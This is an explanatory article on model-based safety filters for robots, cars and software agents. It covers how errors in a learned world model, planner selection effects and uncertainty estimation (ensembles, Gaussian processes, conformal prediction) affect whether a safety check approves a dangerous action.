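# When an agent's safety checks rely on its own possibly mistaken world model

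## What a model-based safety check is

A model-based safety check predicts the outcome of an agent's proposed action, then approves or blocks the action based on that prediction. The agent may be a robot arm, a car, or a program that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. The prediction comes from a world model, which has learned from past data to predict what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. Looking ahead lets an agent reject a dangerous action before taking it, but an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*.

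Engineers long built such checks on handwritten equations of motion. Learned models make them possible for tasks for which nobody can write the equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a check that helps a robot arm avoid spilling an open bag of sweets. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tests a learned model that predicts how nearby vehicles will move in response to a self-driving car. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) also separates proposing from checking, using a separate AI-based system to monitor every trajectory that its driving software proposes. For software agents, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examine checks in which a language model forecasts an action's effects, either to advise the agent or to decide whether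 the action is allowed.

### The check loop

The loop begins with an observation. On the robot arm, two cameras supply images 15 times a second, and a neural network compresses them into a list of numbers called the state, written z. The state is the agent's working summary of the situation. It can leave out details such as how the sweets lie inside the bag, which the cameras do not show.

Next, a policy proposes an action, written a. A policy is any rule that turns a state into an action. The arm's policy was sometimes a trained network and sometimes a person with a hand controller, and the same check was used for both. The world model takes z and a and returns z′, its prediction of the next state.

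A failure test then scores the prediction. The designers must specify which states count as failures, and these form the failure set. A margin function l(z) gives each state a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For a car, l can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. There is no such formula for detecting spilled sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues labelled images by hand and trained a classifier on them.

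If the score is high enough, the agent runs the proposed action. Otherwise, a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure supplies a different action for that step. The agent then observes again and repeats the loop. A safety check that replaces blocked actions in this way is called a safety filter.

### The safety value

Scoring z′ by its margin alone would miss many accidents. A car 2 m from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now but lead to a state from which nobody can prevent a disaster later.

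Safety filters therefore often score a state by its safety value, V(z), which measures how close the agent will come to failure from z if it acts as safely as it can from then on. Below zero, the model predicts that failure cannot be avoided. The safety value satisfies an equation known as the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here l(z) is the current margin, a ranges over every action open to the agent, and z′ is the state that the world model predicts will follow from taking a in z. The inner term gives the highest safety value the agent can reach one step later, according to the model. The outer min takes the smaller of that value and the current margin. Because V appears on both sides, solving the equation passes the low value of a future failure back, step by step, to the states that lead to it.

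The min makes this a measure of safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, adds up rewards over time, so high rewards at some moments can offset a failure at another. With a min, the lowest margin anywhere along the path determines the score, so nothing can offset a failure. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives an equivalent definition without the recursion. Each possible policy has a lowest margin that it would ever reach from z, and V(z) is the highest of these.

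A simulated run by Nakamura and colleagues shows how much the margin and the safety value can differ. A robot arm reached between two standing blocks and knocked them. The safety value dropped below zero at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the failure test flagged only step 28, when they had fallen over.

V can't be solved exactly when the state contains many numbers (544 in one of their experiments), so they trained a network to approximate it on sequences that the world model generated. They also set the approval threshold slightly above zero, at 0.3 for the real arm, to allow for numerical errors and delays, but not for errors in the world model. They point out that even a perfect solution would ensure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure as its own model represents it.

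### The braking example

A check can go wrong even when the agent's beliefs are reasonable. For example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its policy proposes to hold that speed until the obstacle is 15 m away and then brake hard. The check has to judge the car's state when braking begins, 15 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed v that slows at a steady rate b stops in v²/(2b) metres. The agent is unsure of the road's grip, so it assigns 90% probability to b being 8 m/s² and 10% to b being 2 m/s². The margin is the distance left to the obstacle, with any overrun counted as negative. Full braking is the car's safest action in this example, so the safety value is 15 m minus the stopping distance.

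| Braking assumed | Stopping distance | Safety value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (90% likely) | 6.25 m | 8.75 m | approve |
| 2 m/s² (10% likely) | 25 m | −10 m | block |
| 7.4 m/s² (the average) | about 6.8 m | about 8.2 m | approve |

A check that uses the average deceleration works from the bottom row. It approves the plan with more than 8 m to spare, although the agent's own beliefs imply a 10% chance of a crash at about 6.3 m/s. In control theory, acting as if the best estimate were true is called certainty equivalence. Averaging later in the calculation still approves the plan, since the average of the two stopping distances is 8.1 m and the average of the two safety values is 6.9 m, still far above zero. Nakamura and colleagues' filter also averages safety values when its world model gives a spread of possible next states, though they mention using the worst of several samples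 as a more conservative choice.

This problem also occurs in cars that use no learned model. Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, simulated automatic emergency braking in 925 reconstructed German crashes. Their system planned each stop assuming a deceleration of 9 m/s² on every road. The roads' friction coefficient averaged 0.81, which allows braking at about 7.9 m/s², and fell as low as 0.18, which allows about 1.8 m/s². These values are close to the two cases in the example. With one radar and one camera, the system avoided 36.4% of the crashes. Unknown friction was the most common reason for failure, at 27.7% of all cases. When the researchers gave the system the true friction and also removed a rule that delays braking while the driver could still swerve, it avoided 62.3%. They made both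 changes at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the friction information alone.

When the possible outcomes vary continuously, a check based on the average can miss a risk much larger than one in ten. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, simulated thousands of emergency stops from around 30 m/s, varying the speed, grip, slope, weight and air drag. The mean stopping distance was 79.2 m. A car that starts braking at that distance from an obstacle hits it about 47% of the time. Reducing the risk to 1% requires 111.1 m, which is 40% more.

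### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The car's uncertainty about the road is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so more data does not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to both.

A safety check should distinguish uncertainty about the road from random brake failure, even when both give the same chance of a crash. Suppose the grip is certainly good, but a loose connection randomly limits the brakes to 2 m/s² on one press in ten. The forecast for the next stop is still a 10% chance of a crash. A successful test press leaves the risk of the following press at 10%, whereas on the doubtful road a single press would show whether the grip is good. Over twenty such stops, the loose connection causes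 about two crashes, while on the doubtful road, if its grip does not change, either all twenty end in a crash or none do.

Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a deliberately simple case in which all the training data come from one setting and the outcomes there carry no information about a second setting. No amount of such data reduces the uncertainty about the second setting, but one observation made there removes it. Similarly, a million kilometres on other roads might make the car's 90% and 10% figures more precise, but would not reveal which kind of road this one is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way split is too coarse and has caused confusion. For a safety check, the practical question is whether the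 agent can make an observation that would resolve the uncertainty in time.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A check errs when it blocks a safe action (a false alarm) or approves a dangerous one (a missed hazard). A stricter threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, while a better world model can reduce both. *Jev with Foresight* measured both error rates on replayed recordings of real traffic. The learned world model caught 93% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10% of safe ones. A much cruder predictor, which assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity, caught about as many dangerous actions but raised false alarms for 17% of safe ones. At the world model's false-alarm rate, it would have caught only 85% of dangerous actions.

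Better detection did not reduce crashes in that test. The car collided in 2.8% of episodes with the world model and in 1.8% with the constant-velocity predictor, a difference of a few episodes.

A single accuracy score can hide which kind of error a check makes. Nakamura and colleagues compared their image-based filter with one given the true position of a simulated car, and the two had nearly the same overall score (0.984 and 0.987). But the image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, while the other wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. About 22% of the states were truly unsafe, so the image-based filter missed around one unsafe state in seventy, while the other filter missed around one in twenty despite its slightly higher score.

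Some false alarms occur even when the model is accurate. Many filters simulate a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, instead of using the safety value. They approve an action only if the agent could still switch to the backup afterwards and come to rest somewhere safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this can block a safe plan, because the filter tests whether the backup would work rather than the plan itself.

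Trying to avoid false alarms can make model errors more dangerous. To avoid braking unnecessarily, Zimmermann and colleagues' system waits until the last moment when it calculates that braking could still prevent the crash. If the road is more slippery than the system assumes, it brakes too late.

### What the car could do instead

An agent that considers both possible road conditions has options besides carrying on as planned. It could plan for the slippery road. A car braking at 2 m/s² can stop within 15 m only from about 7.7 m/s or less, so the agent would slow down on the approach. This is a simple form of pessimism, which means judging an action by a low estimate of its value, set lower where the model is less certain. Nine times out of ten, the delay is unnecessary.

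The car could also test its brakes. Half a second of hard braking slows it by 4 m/s if the grip is good and by 1 m/s if it is poor, a difference that is easy to detect. Choosing an action partly because its result will improve the model is called probing. The car needs 25 m to stop on the slippery road, so a test that begins with less distance left is too late to prevent the crash.

The agent could instead ask a mentor, a person or system assumed to be safer than the agent in unfamiliar situations. Here that might be a remote operator who has watched other cars slide on the same stretch. Leaving the decision to the mentor is called deferring. At 10 m/s, the car travels 10 m for every second it waits for an answer, unless it slows down.

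Finally, the car could give up the plan and stop at once. This needs no new information, but it ends the journey and may block the lane. The car would also have to brake on the same road whose grip was in doubt. If it decides to stop only when the obstacle is 15 m away, it will still collide if the road is slippery.

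## How errors in the model reach the safety verdict

In the braking example, the agent knew that it was unsure of the road. A learned world model can also be wrong when its forecasts show no uncertainty, and a safety check that relies on them then gives a wrong verdict. Small errors at each step can add up over a long forecast. A planner that compares many plans tends to pick one whose danger the model underestimates. An agent that changes its behavior also reaches situations where nobody has measured the model's accuracy.

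### Errors that accumulate over the forecast

Suppose a check estimates how likely the agent is to fail within the next H steps under a given policy. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error, measured as total variation distance. Then for any state, action and set of possible next states, the model's probability for that set is within ε of the true probability. With ε = 0.01, no one-step probability is off by more than one percentage point.

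Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how model error accumulates by measuring the overlap between the predicted and true state distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. If the model's one-step error is at most ε in total variation, the overlap after one step is at least 1 − ε. Within the shared part, the model and the world start the next step from the same states, so at least a fraction 1 − ε of it stays shared. After H steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^H.

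For safety, treat failure as permanent, so that an agent that has failed stays in a failed state. Whether it fails within H steps then depends only on its state at step H, and the predicted and true probabilities of failure can differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^H

For ε = 0.01 and H = 50, this is about 39%. At the robot arm's 15 observations per second, 50 steps take just over three seconds.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of failing at every step, but its model estimates that chance as zero. The model then predicts that the agent will never fail, when in fact it fails within 50 steps 39% of the time. Most models do better than this because some of their errors overstate the danger and offset those that understate it.

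An older derivation replaces the model with the real world one step at a time. Let W_j be the probability of failure when the model governs the first j steps and the real world governs the rest. W_0 is then the true probability and W_H the model's. Consecutive values differ by at most ε, so the total difference is at most Hε, or 50% in the example. This telescoping argument is one way to prove the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound errors in predicted reward. Its bound is looser than the overlap bound because it can count the same misplaced probability twice. At 200 steps it gives an uninformative 200%, while the overlap bound gives 87%.

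The telescoping form is still useful because it shows which errors matter. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proves a version in which the sum covers only the states and actions that the policy visits in the model's own forecasts. An agent that could estimate its model's error at each of those points could subtract the total from the plan's score. Reward penalties are based on this idea.

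For models that predict a single next state, *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that error growth depends on L, the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states. If each step adds an error of at most e, the error after H steps is at most e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)). Over 50 steps, this bound is about 10e for L = 0.9, 50e for L = 1 and 1,160e for L = 1.1.

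Measured error growth varies just as widely. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models in simple isolated environments, one model had relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially with the length of the forecast. The errors of three others grew much less. Slow growth is not always reassuring, though, because long imagined futures can drift towards familiar states. *SkyJEPA* (2026) compared two models of a quadrotor drone about 30 steps into a forecast. One was adding about 0.14 to its position-and-orientation error at every step, and the other, which predicts in a compressed state, was adding about 0.06. One-step accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for a check that looks far ahead.

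### Choosing the plan with the most favourable error

Suppose the predicted safety value of each plan is its true safety value plus a random error that averages zero. The forecast for a plan picked in advance is then right on average. The forecast for the best-looking plan is too high on average, because a favourable error helps a plan to look best. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, the best-looking of three equally good options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. The same calculation for larger numbers gives:

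| Equally safe plans compared | Average error of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The average grows slowly with the number of plans, N, and never exceeds √(2 ln N), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. But comparing even 100 plans can make a safety check fail. Suppose a car's planner compares 100 plans, each of which would really overrun an obstacle by 3 m, and the errors in the predicted safety values have a standard deviation of 2 m. The check would wrongly approve a given plan only 7% of the time. But the plan with the highest predicted safety value has an average prediction of about +2 m, and the check approves it 99.9% of the time.

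This arithmetic assumes independent errors of equal size. If some of the plans really are safer, the planner chooses partly on merit and the bias shrinks. Bakshi and Bose (2026) note in *Goodhart in the Planner* that an error common to all the plans doesn't affect which one the planner picks. It can still push a dangerous plan over a fixed approval threshold, however.

Other departures from the assumptions make the planner overrate its chosen plan even more. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) notes that the errors of real image-based planners grow with distance from the training data and do not average zero. Suppose 90 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and ten unfamiliar ones have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking familiar plan is overrated by about 2.5 on average and the best-looking unfamiliar one by about 4.6, so the planner usually chooses an unfamiliar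 plan. Errors can also be concentrated in a single plan. Under Bakshi and Bose's worst-case bound, a planner choosing among 100 plans can overrate its choice by as much as 10 standard deviations.

Researchers call this model exploitation. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng published *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* in 2006, but the term became standard after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). That paper defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. It proves that such a reversal exists for practically any imperfect model once the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies. The paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, and it gives a limit on their size. With a one-step error of 0.01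 and an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps, the model cannot rate one policy better than another by more than the reward available in a single step if the other policy is actually better by more than that amount.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues measured how planners exploit model errors by giving two planners the same world model in a simulated maze (*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, 2025). One planner repeatedly adjusted its actions in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance to the goal. The predicted distance fell steadily, but the true distance did not. The other planner sampled many action sequences and searched further around the best ones, and its predictions stayed close to the truth. The first planner reached the goal in 68% of trials and the second in 92%.

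A planner can also exploit the failure test if that test is learned. Bakshi and Bose gave a robot arm a perfect simulator, so the only errors came from a scorer trained on human judgements of which of two recorded motions was better. In a drawer-opening task, one person's 300 judgements agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time, excluding ties. The planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs when it optimized the resulting scores weakly, but in none when it optimized them more strongly.

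A policy trained inside a world model undergoes the same selection throughout its training. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies on generated video, is motivated by the problem that a false success in the video rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can keep the resulting biases after it stops using the model. Software agents face the same problem when plans succeed only inside a language model. Selection also affects the safety value V, because the safety Bellman equation takes the highest value over all actions. Random errors in those values therefore tend to push V up, even if the policy that proposes actions never uses the model.

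Exploitation can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return was too high by about 2, but the planner that used gradients overestimated barely more than those that sampled. The error they shared came from how the researchers had trained the value estimate. The contrast with the maze suggests that exploitation depends on the model and planner, so developers have to measure it for each combination.

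### Accuracy measured on old behaviour

Developers usually test a world model on held-out recordings from the same source as its training data. Suppose 99% of those recordings show familiar situations, in which the model is wrong 0.5% of the time, and 1% show unfamiliar ones, in which it is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate on the test is about 1%. If a new policy then spends 40% of its time in the unfamiliar situations, the same model will be wrong about 20% of the time.

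In general, if the new policy visits some situations up to k times as often as the old one did, the average error can be up to k times as large. Here k is 40. Guarantees for learning from recorded data, including the one Pace and colleagues prove, contain a similar factor for how well the data cover the new policy. If the data never include a situation the new policy visits, the factor is infinite and the test result puts no limit on the error there.

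Robot demonstrations mostly show successes, and the lack of failures matters especially for safety. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a video world model for a robot arm that stacks blocks, opens books, wipes a whiteboard, scoops snacks and draws circles. They then replayed the recorded actions from 50 clips in the model and compared its outcomes with the real ones. After training on expert demonstrations, the model showed success in 11 of the 20 clips in which the robot had failed. Adding recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures, reduced that number to 1. The model also showed failure in 4 of the 30 clips in which the robot had succeeded, up from 2.

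Each improvement to the policy can make the world model inaccurate again. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, reports that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore feeds recordings of every updated policy back into the world model. This remedy requires the agent to act, and sometimes fail, before the model is accurate, which is acceptable when failure means spilled peanuts but not when it means a car crash.

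Training on more data may also leave errors that a planner can exploit. Agrawal and colleagues retrained their model on the real outcomes of the gradient-based planner's actions. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but it did not change on two other tasks, and the gap between predicted and true distance remained. When they instead trained the model on states and actions altered slightly to make its predictions as wrong as possible, success in the maze reached 98%. These findings are consistent with the robot-arm result because Guo and colleagues tested their model on recorded actions, whereas the maze planner searched for new actions that exploited the retrained model's remaining errors.

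### Checking a plan with the planner's own model

If the planner has chosen a plan because the model underestimates the plan's danger, a check that uses the same model will underestimate the danger too, since running the forecast again adds no evidence. The check can still catch a problem if it looks further ahead than the planner or tests for a hazard the planner ignored, but it can't correct the model's forecast.

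A second model helps to the extent that its errors differ from the planner's. In the car example, the chosen plan would actually overrun the obstacle by 3 m, and the planner's average error on it is 2.5 standard deviations in the plan's favour. If a checking model has errors of the same size that correlate with the planner's by ρ, its average error on that plan is 2.5ρ standard deviations.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Average safety value from the check | Chance of approval |
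|---|---|---|
| 1 (same model) | +2 m | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 m | about 40% |
| 0 (independent) | −3 m | 7% |

Training a second network from a different random starting point removes only the errors that came from the starting point. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and internal representations can make both parts of a system fail together. If the training recordings include no icy roads, both networks may expect good grip on ice. A handwritten stopping-distance formula would also be wrong if it took its friction figure from the same faulty sensor as the networks.

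Training the two models on separate data does not fill the gaps either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average, treatments are randomly assigned, and separate data are used to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. The treatment that looks best still has no real benefit, because the choice favours exactly the region where the model is wrong.

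Human judgement can have the same weakness. Bakshi and Bose added a second person's judgements of recorded drawer motions, bringing the total to 500, and the robot did no better. The two people agreed on all 73 pairs where both gave a definite answer. Of the remedies they tried, collecting judgements of the planner's own motions helped most. Bakshi and Bose also tried using ranked pairs to estimate how far to trust the scorer, but this can't reveal a bias that the scorer shares with the person doing the ranking.

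Even a fully independent checker loses its advantage if the planner can keep trying, because retrying selects for the checker's errors as well as the planner's. In the car example, the checker wrongly approves 7% of dangerous plans. If the planner responds to each rejection with another dangerous plan, and the checker's errors on these plans are independent, the chance that one gets through reaches 50% after ten attempts.

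## Measuring what the model does not know

A safety check could discount unreliable forecasts if the agent could tell in advance which ones they are. The agent can estimate how many different answers its data still allow, although it can't measure a forecast's error until the outcome happens. The methods for making this estimate all approximate the same ideal, and each leaves something out.

### A posterior over models

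Ideally, the agent would keep every model that could be true and weight each one by its probability given the data. These weights are the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, a model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to the latest observation.

The car in the braking example starts with a 90% probability of good grip and a 10% probability of a slippery road. Suppose its camera reports a wet surface, which happens on 60% of slippery roads and 20% of roads with good grip. The weights become 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for a slippery road and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for good grip, so the probability of a slippery road rises to 0.06/0.24, or 25%.

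Measuring what a model does not know is easy when there are only two hypotheses. But in a neural network, every setting of the parameters is a separate hypothesis, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over them. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) reviews the usual approximations. Many of them fit a simple distribution around one good setting and miss other settings that explain the data equally well.

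Even an exact posterior covers only the models that the designers included. If one brake has seized and the car is about to spin, both of the car's hypotheses are wrong, and new data will only shift probability between them. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty, a third kind of uncertainty about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate.

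### Splitting the uncertainty

Given a posterior, or an approximation to one, the law of total variance divides the uncertainty about an outcome y into two parts:

Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | θ])

θ stands for one possible model. The first term averages the randomness that each model predicts, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the variance between the models' mean predictions, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

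Under the car's original beliefs, the stopping distance is either 6.25 m or 25 m, and the variance between the two is 0.9 × 0.1 × 18.75², or about 31.6 m². If stops on either road also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 m, that adds 1 m² of aleatoric variance. For the car with the loose brake connection, which is known to fail on one press in ten, the total variance is the same, but all of it is aleatoric.

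When the outcome is yes or no, each model gives a probability p. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p) across the models, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of p, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) shows.

A more common split uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

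epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose four networks predict the chance that a block tower will fall when a robot pulls out one block. The first tower is loose and falls half the time. The second always has the same outcome, but the training data contain too few similar towers for the networks to learn which outcome it is. The third contains a cracked block and always falls, but the training data contain no cracked blocks.

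| Tower | Predicted chances of falling | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Epistemic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.2498 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 bits |
| Unfamiliar | 0.01, 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.2401 | 0.92 bits |
| Cracked | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.0148 | 0.00003 | 0.001 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 for each of the first two towers, so an agent that looked only at the average could not tell them apart. It could with either split, but neither split detects the error on the cracked tower, where the networks agree and are all wrong.

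A world model predicts a whole state, so each network usually outputs a bell curve (a Gaussian) for every number in it. The ordinary entropy of an average of Gaussians has no exact formula. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore use Rényi entropy of order 2, which does:

H₂(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz

Putting H₂ into the same subtraction gives the Jensen–Rényi divergence, their measure of epistemic uncertainty. For two networks that predict a single number, with means d apart and the same standard deviation s, it works out as

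u = −log[(1 + exp(−d²/4s²))/2]

The value of u is zero when the means coincide and rises towards log 2, about 0.69, as they separate. With d = 2 and s = 1, u is 0.38. With d = 2 and s = 4, it is only 0.03, because the same gap is smaller relative to the noise that both networks predict.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution on functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are correlated, and the posterior follows by matrix algebra. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between inputs, and one noiseless observation, the fraction of the original variance that remains at distance d from the observation is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 22% at d = 0.5, 63% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 2, so uncertainty grows away from the data, as it should.

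The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) say in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this kind are harder to scale and so not widely used. Faster approximations exist, but camera images pose another difficulty because the designer needs a kernel that accurately measures how similar two images are.

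The answer also depends heavily on the kernel. If the designer assumes that correlations extend twice as far, the remaining variance at d = 1 falls from 63% to 22% without any new data. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the observations were made, so surprising outcomes do not raise it.

Young used Gaussian processes to show that more data can even increase the epistemic term. Two hypotheses made identical predictions throughout the familiar range and different ones beyond it. As the number of familiar observations grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The extra data fit both hypotheses equally well, but made their predictions at that point sharper and so easier to tell apart.

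### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble replaces the posterior with a handful of networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The spread among their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, is the usual estimate of a world model's epistemic uncertainty. Each network needs its own training run. Seo and colleagues reduce the amount of training by using an ensemble of small predictors alongside one finished world model, though they note that these predictors may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

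An ordinary ensemble captures variation from different starting points but ignores the variation that a different sample of training data would have produced. Jiménez and colleagues measured this gap on an artificial problem for which they could generate fresh data. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each to get the full spread. A ten-network ensemble trained on one dataset underestimated that spread, and training each network on a resampled version of the data (a bootstrap ensemble) didn't close the gap.

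The size of the disagreement can also depend on a training setting, the size of the random starting values. Young analysed linear models with more parameters than data points. Training fixes the combinations of parameters that the data determine and leaves the others at their starting values. If the starting values have size α, the ensemble's variance is therefore α² times a factor that measures how far the input lies outside the directions covered by the data. The exact posterior variance is τ² times the same factor, where τ is how large the true parameters were expected to be. So this ensemble ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, but its disagreement has the right size only if α equals τ.

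Dropout sampling requires training only one network, but each forecast takes several runs. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. If the agent leaves it on when making predictions, the runs give different answers, and their spread serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The spread depends on the fraction the designer chooses. Dropout also smooths the network's predictions, and Jiménez and colleagues point out that the resulting systematic error doesn't appear in the spread.

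### Distance from the data

Other methods measure how unusual the input is, without using the predictions. One averages the distance from the current state and action to the k most similar pairs in the training data. Another trains a separate model to estimate the probability density of the training data. Either can work with a single world model, but the first requires storing the training data and searching it for every forecast.

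Both need a sensible way to measure distance. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) explain that straight-line distance between images means little, and that distance between compressed states is unreliable because the compression can contain sharp jumps. They instead measure how much the predicted next state changes along a path between two points.

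A density check also works better when it covers the action as well as the predicted state. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 safe drives of a simulated car, so every failure was out of distribution. A check based on the density of the predicted state alone detected only 56% of the unsafe states. Using the density of the state and action together raised this to 87%, and the Jensen–Rényi measure detected 95%. The predicted state is a poor guide because a world model given an unfamiliar input often predicts a familiar-looking result. In one example, the car drove into an obstacle, which never happened in the training data, and the model's next image showed the car somewhere safe.

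Distance from the data is still only a proxy for error. A model that has learned a simple law may predict well far from its data, and a model can also be wrong near its data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), ensemble disagreement ranked forecasts by error better than distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.52 for one kind of world model and 0.42 against 0.14 for another. (A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation.) A score combining the two had helped on the model family Vakalis designed it for, but it did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both of these kinds of model.

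### When the models agree and are all wrong

Low disagreement shows that training led all the networks to the same answer. The answer is right only if nothing misled them all.

A systematic error in the training method can make every network in an ensemble wrong in the same way. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where the data had almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations, so they disagreed little there. Their errors were also counted as noise in the data, which raised the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that relied on this split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that more data could not help, when a better-fitted model would remove the error.

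Missing data can have the same effect. Young gave eight networks a noisier version of the problem in which the training data contained no information about a second setting. In that setting, a hidden fact, equally likely to be true or false, determined the outcome with 90% reliability, so the best available prediction was 50%. As all eight networks moved towards that prediction, their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. This result concerns networks trained across many datasets, which can learn to predict 50% in such cases. A network trained once on a single dataset is closer to the linear case above.

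Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and using held-out data or expert knowledge to check separately for systematic error. But in the linear case the estimate can also be too high, so it isn't a dependable lower bound.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A safety check has to turn an error estimate into a decision. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past errors and needs no assumption about how the model works. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the ordinary version, called split conformal prediction. For the car, it would go as follows:

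1. Set aside some recorded stops that played no part in training, say 99.
2. Give each one a score. Here the score is the real stopping distance minus the predicted one.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of misses, α, say 5%.
4. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 1.8 m.
5. Add 1.8 m to every new prediction.

If the new stop is like the recorded ones, the car will then stop within the extended distance at least 95% of the time. This is because the new stop's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the threshold. A stricter rate needs more data. With α = 1%, the method needs at least 99 recorded stops to give a finite threshold.

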